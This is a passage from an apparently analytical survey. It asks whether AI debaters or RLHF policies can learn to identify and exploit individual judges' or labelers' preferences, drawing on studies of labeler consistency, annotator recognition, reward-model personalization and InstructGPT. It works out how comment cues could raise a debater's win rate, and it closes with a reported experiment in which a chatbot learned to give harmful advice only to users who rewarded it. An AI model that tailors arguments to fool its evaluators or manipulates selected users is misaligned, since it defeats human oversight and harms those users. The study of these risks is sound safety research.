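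They also tested whether they could predict who would be inconsistent. For each labeler and each theme in PluriHarms, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance of random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict the person's ratings. Demographics, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in this ratio across 97 people. In the fitted model, differences between labelers accounted for about 11 percent of the remaining variance and differences between themes for about 51 percent, so consistency depended much more on the theme than on the person. The ratio is an imperfect measure of consistency because the prompts within a theme can themselves differ in how harmful they are.

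A labeler's preferences may also change over time. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged strain, such as weeks of reading distressing material, could lead labelers to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If 20 percent of labels came from people under such strain, and the strain raised their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, an even split would become 53 to 47. A reward model would then score the comforting answer 0.12 points higher. With the penalty τ at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, training would multiply the odds of that answer by 3.3.

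In the sum from the first section, these shifts belong to *c*, the term for change in one person over time. But labelers who work for the same company on the same schedule may change together, in which case the shift acts like a shared bias while it lasts. This would make each person less consistent but the labelers more alike, so a debater would gain less from telling judges apart. The time of day could also become a cue. If judges tired late in the day and began to favor short arguments, a debater could shorten its arguments at that hour without knowing who the judge was.

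Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no data from raters. Their evidence comes from related kinds of work, mainly content moderation, where reports describe repeated exposure to violent material, high quotas and little support. They propose looking for preferences that drift within a work session, changes that appear in many raters at once, and effects concentrated on prompts about distress or loss. Preferences that stayed stable after accounting for the topic, the model version and the instructions would count against the hypothesis.

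### How a labeler can be erratic and still have a taste

These findings are compatible, mainly because a taste that is hard to see in one judgment can be plain in the average of many. In the previous section's example, judges' tastes for length had a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 1. If each judge gives two separate sets of *n* scores, the correlation across judges between the two averages is

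$$\rho_n = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}$$

The correlation is only 0.2 for single scores, so anyone who asked these judges the same thing twice would conclude that they had hardly any preferences. It rises to 0.71 for averages of ten scores and 0.93 for averages of 50. Ghafouri and colleagues' own data are consistent with this. Most PluriHarms labelers varied less within a theme than in random sets of their ratings, so their answers had some structure even though individual pairs often conflicted.

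The two groups of researchers also measured different behavior. A person can explain things in a regular way and still have no settled view on how good a greeting is. A debater can recognize a judge by regular writing habits, but this helps the debater only if the judge's verdicts also follow stable preferences. The imitation experiments give stronger evidence of regular writing habits than of stable preferences.

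Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict labelers' inconsistency from their traits, but this does not show that labelers are alike, because equally consistent labelers can still want different things. The labelers did differ in severity, with the less consistent half rating prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half.

Inconsistency slows down targeting. Suppose a judge has a 20-point preference for technical prose but follows it in only half of all debates and ignores style in the rest. The preference then averages 10 points across all debates, and by the earlier arithmetic a debater needs four times as many verdicts to detect it equally clearly. Preferences may also vary by subject, so that a judge has firm tastes in arguments about medicine and none in arguments about geography.

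### Magistrates who decide a thousand cases each

Professional judges have longer records. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who decide whether to release a defendant on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, or to set cash bail. The data contain 22,361 cases, or roughly 1,000 per magistrate, about as many as each judge decided in the earlier example of ten judges and 10,000 debates.

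For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues found all the small decision trees that fit the decisions about as well as the best one. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, here about things like the defendant's age, record and charge. They counted a decision as unexplained if every tree predicted it wrongly. The share of unexplained decisions ranged from 2 to 33 percent across magistrates, and was about 18 percent overall.

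They then read the hearing records for 100 unexplained cases and found a reason in all of them. Sometimes a form contained an error. In other cases, the magistrate knew about charges in another county or a detail missing from the database, such as how violent an assault had been. Apparent inconsistency can therefore be a response to information that the researchers lack. This is weaker evidence than 100 out of 100 suggests, because a reader who already knows the outcome can often find a detail that seems to explain it. Still, a debater would have an advantage over these researchers because it has access to the same arguments as its judge.

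After the researchers removed the cases that similar trees could not predict, trees at most five questions deep matched between 75 and 100 percent of each magistrate's decisions, and at least 85 percent for 17 of the 21. Removing those cases somewhat inflated these figures, so the comparison between magistrates is more informative. Trees fitted to one magistrate were wrong on about 6 percent of that magistrate's cases and on a far larger share of two colleagues' cases. For another pair of magistrates, the two models gave different predictions for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger. Some magistrates did resemble each other, however. Trees fitted to one of them were wrong on around 25 percent of both that magistrate's cases and a colleague's.

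Manchanda and colleagues also matched similar cases and found that two of them got the same ruling 76 percent of the time when one magistrate decided both, and about 55 percent when different magistrates did. Overall, magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of cases. If they all refused at that rate and otherwise decided at random, any two rulings would agree 71 percent of the time. Agreement as low as 55 percent therefore suggests that some magistrates released people far more often than others, unless the matching changed the mix of cases. Part of the gap between 76 and 55 percent may reflect differences in general leniency rather than different views about particular defendants.

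In debate, the counterpart of a lenient magistrate might be a judge who tends to side with whoever speaks last. A debater can't exploit this tendency if it doesn't choose the speaking order. A magistrate who treats young defendants differently is more like a judge who prefers certain kinds of argument, and a debater can exploit that preference because it chooses its arguments. The study makes it plausible that people who decide many similar cases develop different and fairly regular rules. It provides less evidence about whether they would do so when every debate concerns a new question.

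### Recognizing people from what they write

A debater can make use of judges' consistency only if it can tell the judges apart. The classic experiments on recognizing annotators studied people who wrote the text themselves. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used three datasets for training and testing language models in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* Crowdworkers had written multiple-choice questions for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. For MNLI, they had read one sentence and written another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. Geva and colleagues report that the five most productive writers wrote about 70 percent of CommonsenseQA, 53 percent of OpenBookQA and 22 percent of MNLI.

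In their first experiment, Geva and colleagues added a code identifying the writer to each example and trained BERT, a small language model, to answer the questions. Accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MNLI. It also rose from 53.6 to 55.3 percent on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could easily be chance (*p* was about 0.12). Knowing the writer can help if, for instance, one person tends to make the correct option the longest. Training on such data therefore rewards a model for identifying who wrote each example.

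The second experiment tested whether BERT could identify the writer from the text alone, choosing among the five most productive people and a category for everyone else. Geva and colleagues measured success by F1, which combines how often the model was right when it named a person with what share of that person's examples it found. A perfect score is 1. On CommonsenseQA, the scores were between 0.76 and 0.91. On OpenBookQA, BERT scored 0.8 for the most productive writer, who had written 24 percent of the dataset. On MNLI, every score was below 0.5.

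MNLI's most productive writer contributed nearly 40,000 examples, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the poor result on that dataset. One possible reason is that MNLI workers wrote only one sentence per example, in response to someone else's, which leaves little room for personal habits. Another is that each of these writers wrote a small share of the data, and high F1 scores are harder to reach for rare categories.

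In the third experiment, Geva and colleagues tested BERT on writers who were absent from its training data. For each of five different groups of five infrequent writers, they removed the group's examples from the training data, tested the model on them, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by between 12 and 23 points. On CommonsenseQA it was lower for two groups, by up to 10 points, but the results varied so much between repeated runs that the individual figures are unreliable. On MNLI it was lower for three groups, by up to 5 points.

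Geva and colleagues tested whether new writers' questions were simply harder. They held out each of the five most productive writers in turn, then moved between 10 and 30 percent of that person's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. If the questions were just harder, a few examples should not help much. Accuracy rose quickly on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, by 10 to 20 points for all five writers, but hardly changed on MNLI. BERT evidently did worse on new writers in the first two datasets because it had not been trained on their particular habits. Those datasets were smaller than MNLI and depended more heavily on a few writers.

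Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, report the same poor generalization to new writers on 1,225 reading questions from 73 crowdworkers. They also logged the time people spent, their keystrokes, how much they copied from the passage, and whether they entered the correct answer before the wrong ones. Several of these measures, averaged for each person, correlated moderately with scores on tests of whether people resist an intuitive but wrong answer. The habits therefore seem to depend partly on the person, not just on the passage. Some also leave traces outside the text, so if a debater's input recorded how long the judge took to reply, for example, the delay could help the debater tell judges apart.

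The drop on unseen writers resembles pool fitting, and the recognition scores show that a person's text can serve as a cue. But Geva and colleagues' crowdworkers wrote both the text and the correct answer, while a debate judge who only votes on the debaters' arguments supplies neither. The results apply more directly to labelers who write their own prompts, as in the Anthropic interface described earlier, and to judges who take part in the debate.

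### Judges who only vote

Votes can also reveal individual habits. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected eight datasets in which people labeled existing text, for tasks such as detecting hate speech or choosing the funnier of two sentences. Models received either a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each labeler or a vector summarizing that person's labels on other examples. At least one of these methods improved predictions of individual labels on six of the eight datasets. For one model, accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent on an emotion dataset with 82 labelers, who had each labeled over 2,000 examples on average. On a hate speech dataset with 819 labelers and about 60 labels each, it rose from 75 to 77 percent. The summaries of past labels also formed clusters, which suggests that some labelers share similar habits. Such groups would make labelers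 easier to target, as in the two-camp example.

Deng and colleagues told the models who the labeler was, so they tested how useful that information is, not whether a model can infer it. The way they supplied it also mattered. When they put only the labeler's code in front of the text, as Geva and colleagues had done, accuracy fell from 63 to 61 percent on the emotion data and from 75 to 65 percent on the hate speech data. Too few examples is an unlikely explanation for the drop on the emotion data, because each person had labeled so many. Chen and colleagues' shared adapter, which also received only a code, had similar trouble. A debater that could see a judge's code would therefore not necessarily learn to use it, though all of these experiments used small models. Using a larger model may not be enough to fix this. When Chen and colleagues gave much larger models examples in the prompt,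 the models did better at the labeling task itself but not consistently better at imitating the individual labeler.

A vote is also limited as a cue because it arrives after the debater has finished. It can affect how the debater behaves with that judge only in a later debate, and only if the debater has some record of earlier verdicts and knows, or can guess, that the same judge has returned. Developers could create this situation accidentally, for instance by giving debaters notes from earlier rounds while one judge works through a batch.

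A modest record would be enough for a debater to make a useful guess about a judge's preference. Suppose that, in the two-camp example, a debater had notes on the results of 20 debates it had argued in a technical style before the same judge. It would expect about 13 wins if the judge liked technical prose and about 9 if not, and could guess the judge's camp correctly about 81 percent of the time. By the earlier formula, matching its style to that guess would raise its win rate from 55 to about 61 percent.

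### What a judge's questions and comments could reveal

The work of Chen and colleagues is again the best available guide to how much a judge's remarks during a debate would reveal about the judge's identity, because their labelers wrote about the same items. In Geva and colleagues' data, a classifier might have recognized a writer partly by topic. When four people explain their answers to the same question, a classifier can't use the topic to tell them apart.

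Chen and colleagues used a small language model to turn each label and explanation into a vector that represents its meaning, then subtracted the part it shared with the item. A classifier trained on half of the items identified the labeler from a single VariErr annotation 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When the vector represented the item, label and explanation together, accuracy was 41.9 percent because the item's content dominated. Averaging the vectors of several annotations by the same person cancels more of the content and leaves the person's habits. Accuracy was 96.4 percent when 50 annotations were averaged.

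Accuracy was also high with much smaller groups of annotations. In another set of tests on new items, it was 84 percent with five annotations and 95 percent with ten. On the paraphrase data, it was 99.8 percent with five. Many VariErr explanations are a single short sentence, about as long as a question a judge might ask.

The next table applies the VariErr figures to the two-camp example. It assumes that there are four judges, two in each camp, and that when the debater mistakes one judge for another, it is equally likely to pick any of the other three. A wrong guess therefore picks a judge from the right camp a third of the time. Without any cue, the debater wins 55 percent of debates.

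| Comments the debater has read | Right judge | Right camp | Debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5% | 71% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 89% | 62.8% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 97% | 64.3% |

One comment provides almost half of the possible gain, which is 10 points. These figures are optimistic for a debater because recognizing one of four people is easier than recognizing one of 40, and Chen and colleagues caution against assuming that their results carry over to larger groups. More important, their classifier learned from examples labeled with names. A debater learns only from wins and losses, so it must discover which features of a comment go with which taste while also learning which style each taste rewards. The figures describe how much information the text contains, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning may extract far less.

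A general-purpose language model might already have some skill at matching authors before any training on the judges in question. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large language model. They showed it one of their imitations and the four people's real annotations of the same item, then asked which person's annotation the imitation most resembled. With imitations from the best Qwen3 adapters, it picked the intended person 33 percent of the time on VariErr and 56 percent on the paraphrase data, against 25 percent for guessing. These scores depend on the quality of the imitations as well as on DeepSeek's skill, so they don't show how well it would match genuine writing. But they suggest that a single short text is often weak evidence of authorship, even for a large model, and that the strength of the evidence varies greatly between tasks.

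A comment can reveal a judge's interests as well as the judge's identity. A judge who asks for a statistic has shown an interest in statistics, and a debater can act on that without knowing who the judge is. Often it should, because answering the judge's question is part of arguing well. The debater is targeting the judge when it goes further than the question requires, for example by filling the rest of its case with numbers because judges who ask such questions tend to reward them.

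Chen and colleagues' results suggest that developers could not hide judges' identities just by making superficial changes to standardize their comments. They removed from the vectors everything that a linear model could predict from visible features of the writing, including length, punctuation, hedging and use of the first person. A classifier that received groups of VariErr annotations still identified the right person 98 percent of the time. It must have relied on something else, such as what each person tended to notice in an item or which label they chose. Having another model rewrite every comment might remove more, but a rewrite that kept the judge's question would still show what the judge had chosen to ask about.

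## Evidence from reward models and released models: how much of their labelers they carry

If a reward model has learned its labelers' personal tastes, it should predict their choices better than it predicts other people's. OpenAI tested this on InstructGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors had ranked the outputs of OpenAI's models. The researchers divided the resulting comparisons into five groups by labeler, with roughly the same amount of data in each. They trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated the process until every group had served as the test. The reward models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labelers in their training set and 69.6 percent of those made by held-out labelers. (An appendix attaches the two figures to the opposite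 groups, but the main text calls the held-out result "a small decrease".)

The 2.8-point gap is larger than the stated margins of error of 0.4 and 0.9 points, so it is probably not due to chance. It is still small. Guessing would be right half the time, and the reward models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing when tested on new labelers.

Even a perfect reward model of this kind would make many mistakes, because it isn't told who is choosing and the best it can do is predict the answer that most labelers prefer. OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. If they were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, always picking the majority's answer would be right 72.6 percent of the time. If the majority were equally large on every comparison, it would be right 84 percent of the time. The reward models' accuracy of 72.4 percent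 is therefore between 0.2 and about 11 points below the best possible. Even a perfect model of this kind couldn't account for the tastes that set one labeler against the majority, whether or not that labeler helped to train it.

### What the three-point gap can and cannot show

Pool fitting would produce a gap like this. Suppose the five groups were the same size, so that each reward model learned from 32 people, and the population is evenly split between preferring long and short answers. By chance, the 32 people in a group will lean slightly one way. Because each member contributed to that lean, a member shares the group's preference about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an outsider. In a group of ten, a member would share it 60 percent of the time.

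The gap may have other causes. OpenAI revised its instructions during the project, so a group that did most of its work late may have followed slightly different rules. Labelers also wrote some of the prompts. If they ranked answers to their own prompts, the wording could have indicated which labeler was ranking.

The test does not show how the reward models would perform with the general public. All the labelers had passed OpenAI's screening for agreement with its researchers, worked from the same instructions, and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. If this process selected people who liked cautious answers, or taught labelers to like them, the held-out group would like them too.

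We also can't learn much about individuals from the gap, because opposite tastes cancel out. If half the labelers in every group strongly preferred technical prose and the other half plain prose, there would be no gap, but a debater that could tell them apart could still gain a lot. A small gap is therefore evidence against severe fitting to the labeler pool, but not against targeting specific judges.

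OpenAI also tested the finished policies. It hired more labelers from the same vendors and asked them to compare outputs. These new labelers had produced no training data and had not gone through the screening, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers".

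The conclusion is reasonable but limited, because GPT-3 was a weak baseline. It often failed to follow the instruction in the prompt, and labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85 percent of the time, which is a lead of 1.7 points in the Bradley–Terry formula. If 0.16 points of that lead came from the chance preferences of a small pool of labelers, as in the earlier example of ten judges, labelers outside the pool would still prefer InstructGPT 83 percent of the time. The test had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, so it could not have detected the difference. Comparing two models of similar quality but different style would have been a more sensitive test.

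A change in the instructions may also have hidden some of the model's fit to its labeler pool. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The training labelers therefore judged the final model by a different standard from the one it had learned from them.

Unscreened labelers agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, more often than the screened training labelers did. Screening does not seem to have made the training labelers unusually alike, unless the unscreened labelers compared outputs that differed more in quality.

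### What a reward model gains from knowing the labeler

Researchers can measure individual taste more directly by giving a reward model the labeler's identity and checking how much its predictions improve. Let *p_j* be the probability that labeler *j* prefers answer *A* to answer *B*. As in the game described earlier, a shared model can only pick the overall favorite, while a personalized model can pick each person's own. The difference in accuracy between the two, if both are as good as possible, is

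$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}_j\Big[\,|2p_j-1|\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\,j\text{'s favorite is not the overall favorite}\,\}\Big]$$

A personalized model predicts choices better than a shared one only for labelers who prefer the less popular answer, and the gain is larger if they prefer it consistently. Suppose 60 percent of labelers choose the technical answer four times out of five, and the other 40 percent choose the plain answer four times out of five. A shared model predicts 56 percent of their choices correctly and a personalized one 80 percent, so averaging out predictable individual taste lowers accuracy by 24 points.

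The gain in accuracy is zero for the four labelers in the first section because none of them prefers plain prose, and a debater would not benefit from telling them apart either. The gain therefore reflects the kind of disagreement that makes targeting individual labelers worthwhile.

Most recent designs build each person's taste out of shared parts. In the version by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, the score that labeler *j* gives an answer is

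$$r_j(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{jb}\,R_b(x,y)$$

Each *R_b* is a score shared by all labelers, and *w_jb* is the weight that labeler *j* puts on it. One score might reward detail and another brevity. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so with a single score (*B* = 1) the formula reduces to an ordinary shared reward model. The developer trains the scores on everyone's comparisons and estimates only the weights for a new person. Bose and colleagues report that the method predicted unseen users' choices better than earlier methods did on several datasets.

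Barreto and colleagues used nearly the same design in the simulations described earlier. In the most divided version of their population, raters were equally likely to like or dislike each of the 13 features. Every type of rater therefore had an exact opposite that was equally common, so no shared model could be expected to predict new raters' choices better than a coin flip, and any accuracy above 50 percent had to come from information about the individual. In one test, the personalized model correctly predicted about 70 percent of new raters' choices after ten comparisons from each.

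They also tried a simpler approach, training an ordinary reward model on everyone's comparisons without identifying the raters, then refitting its final layer to each new rater. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged. The original training had apparently not produced features that distinguish one rater from another, so individual tastes were missing from the model's internal representation as well as its scores. If the same is true of real people, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model can learn little about individual raters' tastes from it.

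In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of raters, eight for one dataset and ten for another. They held out each reward model in turn and gave the personalized model 50 of the held-out model's choices. In most cases the personalized model matched or clearly beat the shared one. However, they had first removed every comparison on which two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority, which made the remaining data more contentious than usual. Each reward model had also been trained on many people's choices, so its preferences were already an average. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger gain with real individuals, who should differ more. But real people are also less consistent than a fixed model, which would make the gain smaller.

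### Predicting real people

Results from shared reward models suggest that personalization could recover preferences that these models miss. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that generates scoring criteria for each user, and reports results for ordinary shared models as a baseline. On PRISM, the collection of feedback from many countries, a shared model with 8 billion parameters predicted 63.3 percent of choices and one with 70 billion predicted 63.4 percent. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, the larger model did better, with 71.1 percent against 67.2.

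The larger model did not improve on the small one on PRISM, which suggests that poor comprehension of the answers did not cause the small model's failure. More likely, PRISM's users want different things or choose inconsistently. A personalized model can correct for different preferences but not for inconsistency, and the ratings described in the previous section show that some of these users contradicted themselves.

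PRISM's design also makes any gain from personalization hard to interpret. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) explains that PRISM's collection method prevents users from having prompts in common, so researchers cannot see how two people judge the same answers. Suppose one user asks for recipes and another for legal advice, and everyone prefers short recipes and long legal advice. The two users would appear to prefer different lengths even though they agree. A reward model could in principle learn from the prompts that the preferred length depends on the topic, but when data are scarce, it may use the user's identity as a proxy for the topic.

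*Reward Factorization* uses a stricter test to rule out gains from memorizing a person or a prompt. Neither the users nor the prompts in its test set appear in the training data, and the model estimates each new user's weights from separate comparisons on prompts seen in training.

Gains for familiar raters mean that their past choices reveal something stable about them, which a debater facing a persistent pool of judges would need. But gains for new raters after a few comparisons mean that people's tastes are largely combinations of common ones, so replacing judges regularly would offer less protection.

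### What happens to a split vote

Some datasets collect several labels for each comparison, but developers often merge them before training. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) notes that current methods use a majority vote or a similar rule, which discards a good deal of information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of comparisons in MultiPref and similar datasets received split votes.

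A majority vote records the same win whether three of four labelers prefer an answer or all four do. Developers can keep more information by training on the share of votes instead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a three-to-one split then gives a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1 points, whether one labeler firmly disagrees or all four are slightly unsure.

Fang and colleagues consider reward models that predict a spread *s* for each answer as well as a score *r*:

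$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. Doubling every score and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the spread. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels per answer, one recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high one. They report that this improved both reward models and the policies trained on them across four datasets.

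They obtained the extra labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the estimated spread depends partly on those models' standards. A large spread also shows only that an answer is contentious, not who likes it. A developer could use the spread to find the comparisons where personal taste matters most, but a policy could not use it to target anyone.

### Reward models compared with their annotators

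A reward model can match many of its labelers' choices and still learn different priorities. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tested for this using two sets of safety comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4o decide which of the two answers in each comparison better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty".

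When all the principles that favored either answer favored the same one, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the labelers chose the other. When the principles conflicted, as they did in 15 to 20 percent of comparisons, the researchers worked out how highly the labelers ranked each principle. They did the same for reward models and language models. The distance between two rankings is the percentage of pairs of principles they put in opposite order, so identical rankings score 0 and unrelated ones about 50.

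| Source of the choices | Against consensus, HH-RLHF (%) | Against consensus, PKU (%) | Distance from labelers' ranking, HH-RLHF | Distance from labelers' ranking, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labelers | 28.9 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama reward model | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama policy before RLHF | 66.1 | 48.2 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama policy after RLHF | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
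| Mistral policy before RLHF | 8.0 | 58.7 | 39.1 | 42.3 |
| Mistral policy after RLHF | 9.1 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |

The reward models learned much of their labelers' ranking. PKU's labelers also judged helpfulness and safety separately. The ranking based on their helpfulness judgments was 26 points from the one based on their general preferences, and the ranking based on safety was 32 points from it. The reward models' rankings were closer to the general-preference ranking, at about 16 points.

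The reward models also went against the consensus in about 22 percent of cases, nearly as often as the labelers, who did so in 28.9 percent of cases on HH-RLHF. If the labelers' departures had all been random slips, a good reward model would have averaged them out and followed the consensus almost every time. Some of the reward models' departures could be their own mistakes, but some probably reflect a pattern that many labelers shared. That pattern need not be a bias, because GPT-4o may have misjudged which answer followed a principle, or the labelers may have cared about something that was not among the 21 principles.

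Buyl and colleagues also tested the most downloaded reward model for each dataset, which had been trained on other data as well. These models were farther from the labelers' rankings, by 28 points on HH-RLHF and 36 on PKU. A reward model therefore seems to learn standards specific to its dataset, which come from the instructions and prompts as well as the labelers. Because Buyl and colleagues treat everyone who labeled a dataset as a single annotator, their results describe the pool and don't show how much any one labeler contributed.

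The priorities did not appear to pass from the reward models to the policies. After RLHF, all four policies were slightly farther from the labelers' rankings than before, though the changes were within statistical uncertainty. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to transfer the labelers' way of weighing principles.

Their measurement is open to some doubt because they asked each policy which of two answers was better and did not examine what it wrote. On HH-RLHF, the Llama policy opposed the consensus in about two-thirds of the cases where it stated a preference, compared with the half expected by chance. A policy that answers such questions so poorly might still have absorbed the labelers' tastes in its writing. GPT-4o's very low rates of disagreement are also uninformative, because GPT-4o itself determined the consensus.

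An odd preference in a reward model may come from something other than its labelers. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) built a toy example with eight prompts, eight possible responses and an ideal annotator who always chose the right one. The training data contained two comparisons for each prompt. The reward model and the policy trained on it both ended up far from correct, which Yan and colleagues attribute to thin data and disturbances in training. When they added three reward models trained from different random starting points and gave weight to the worst case among them, the policy learned the right responses.

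Developers could use the same idea to look for the source of a reward model's preference by retraining the model on the same labels from a new random start. If the preference disappears, it was an accident of training. If it persists, the cause may be the labelers or a gap in the data, which retraining does not fill.

### How few people may stand behind a released model

InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Split equally among 40 labelers, that is about 825 prompts each, close to the thousand verdicts per judge in the earlier debate example. Most comparisons had only one labeler, so OpenAI could rarely check whether a second would have agreed. Ouyang and colleagues say they kept the team small so they could communicate closely with people who did the work full time.

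Labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so there were many more comparisons than prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, all from one person in one sitting. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these comparisons into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from a prompt together. The model overfitted to particular sets of answers rather than to particular people, but this illustrates how a dataset can contain far fewer independent judgments than comparisons.

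Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey about themselves, three-quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the group did not represent everyone who would use the model.

Anthropic gave the labelers of HH-RLHF more freedom than OpenAI gave its labelers, whom it screened and instructed in detail. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2022 account, in which the researchers chose to "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmless. The researchers hoped that the diversity of the data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking. This approach leaves more room for personal taste, and the variance formula implies that whether those tastes cancel depends on how many people did most of the labeling. We would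 therefore learn more from a test that held out groups of labelers on Anthropic's data than we did from the one on OpenAI's.

Some developers now use language models as labelers because they are cheaper than people. If one model labels everything, the pool has only one labeler. AI labels are not necessarily more accurate than human labels. In an evaluation by Yan and colleagues, human labelers agreed with domain experts about 70 percent of the time, and a group of AI agents did so about 64 percent of the time.

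### Tracing a released model's habits

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT's hedging came partly from the instructions they gave its labelers. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model wrote that there was no way to predict this accurately because too many factors were involved. The instructions told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or admitting what one doesn't know. Labelers may therefore have preferred answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. If so, OpenAI's instructions gave the whole pool of labelers this preference.

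InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training data contained few prompts with false premises. The labelers may also have liked agreeable answers, but the researchers did not test either explanation experimentally. The two cases show why a released model's behavior is weak evidence of its labelers' preferences unless researchers can also examine how it was trained.

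Opinions are difficult to trace for the same reason. A model whose political views resemble its labelers' may have learned them from the labels, or from web text before any labeler saw its answers. Ouyang and colleagues add that their own instructions and the prompts of OpenAI's customers also influenced what the model learned. Comparing a model's opinions before and after preference training would help separate these influences from the web text, but it would show only what the labelers had in common.

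Figures from Buyl and colleagues allow a rough check of whether a released model inherited the priorities of its own company's labelers. If Claude had inherited the priorities of the people who labeled HH-RLHF for Anthropic, its ranking of principles should be closer to the labelers' ranking than other companies' models are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranking was 36.6 points away from the labelers' and that of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 35.1, which is no meaningful difference. This is only weak evidence against inheritance, because Anthropic may not have used those labels for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later training could have changed its priorities.

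Vocabulary is harder still to interpret, because training can make a word more common even if nobody likes it. Under the rule that Shapira and colleagues derived, preference training increases the use of a word if answers containing it score higher on average. Chatbots are known for overusing "delve", perhaps because labelers like the word itself, or because they like long, formal answers, in which it often occurs. The model may also have used the word often before preference training began.

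An experiment could separate these explanations by showing labelers pairs of texts that differ only in whether they contain "delve". If labelers preferred the texts with the word, and the model used it more after preference training, their taste would be a plausible cause of the increase. But this would be evidence of pool fitting or of a bias most people share, not of judge-specific targeting.

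## Training experiments in which a policy learns to treat evaluators differently

Outsiders rarely know which evaluators rewarded which behavior when a released model was trained, so they cannot tell from its habits whether training taught it to treat evaluators differently. Researchers who run the training can choose which evaluators reward which behavior, then compare how the policy acts with each. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a chatbot trained on ratings from simulated users. The chatbot learned to give harmful advice to the few users who rewarded such advice and sensible advice to the rest.

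### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and seldom behaved badly. They placed it in four kinds of conversation, in which it acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like gambling, drinking or theft, tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, advised users who were considering a risky choice, and answered political questions. Language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10.

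After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth as examples of a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as examples of a thumbs down. They then updated the policy with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad, not comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. Let ρ be the logarithm of π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*), which measures how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the reference model. Apart from weights that balance the two kinds of label, KTO maximizes the average of

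$$\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z)\big)\ \text{for a thumbs up}, \qquad \sigma\big(\beta(z-\rho)\big)\ \text{for a thumbs down}$$

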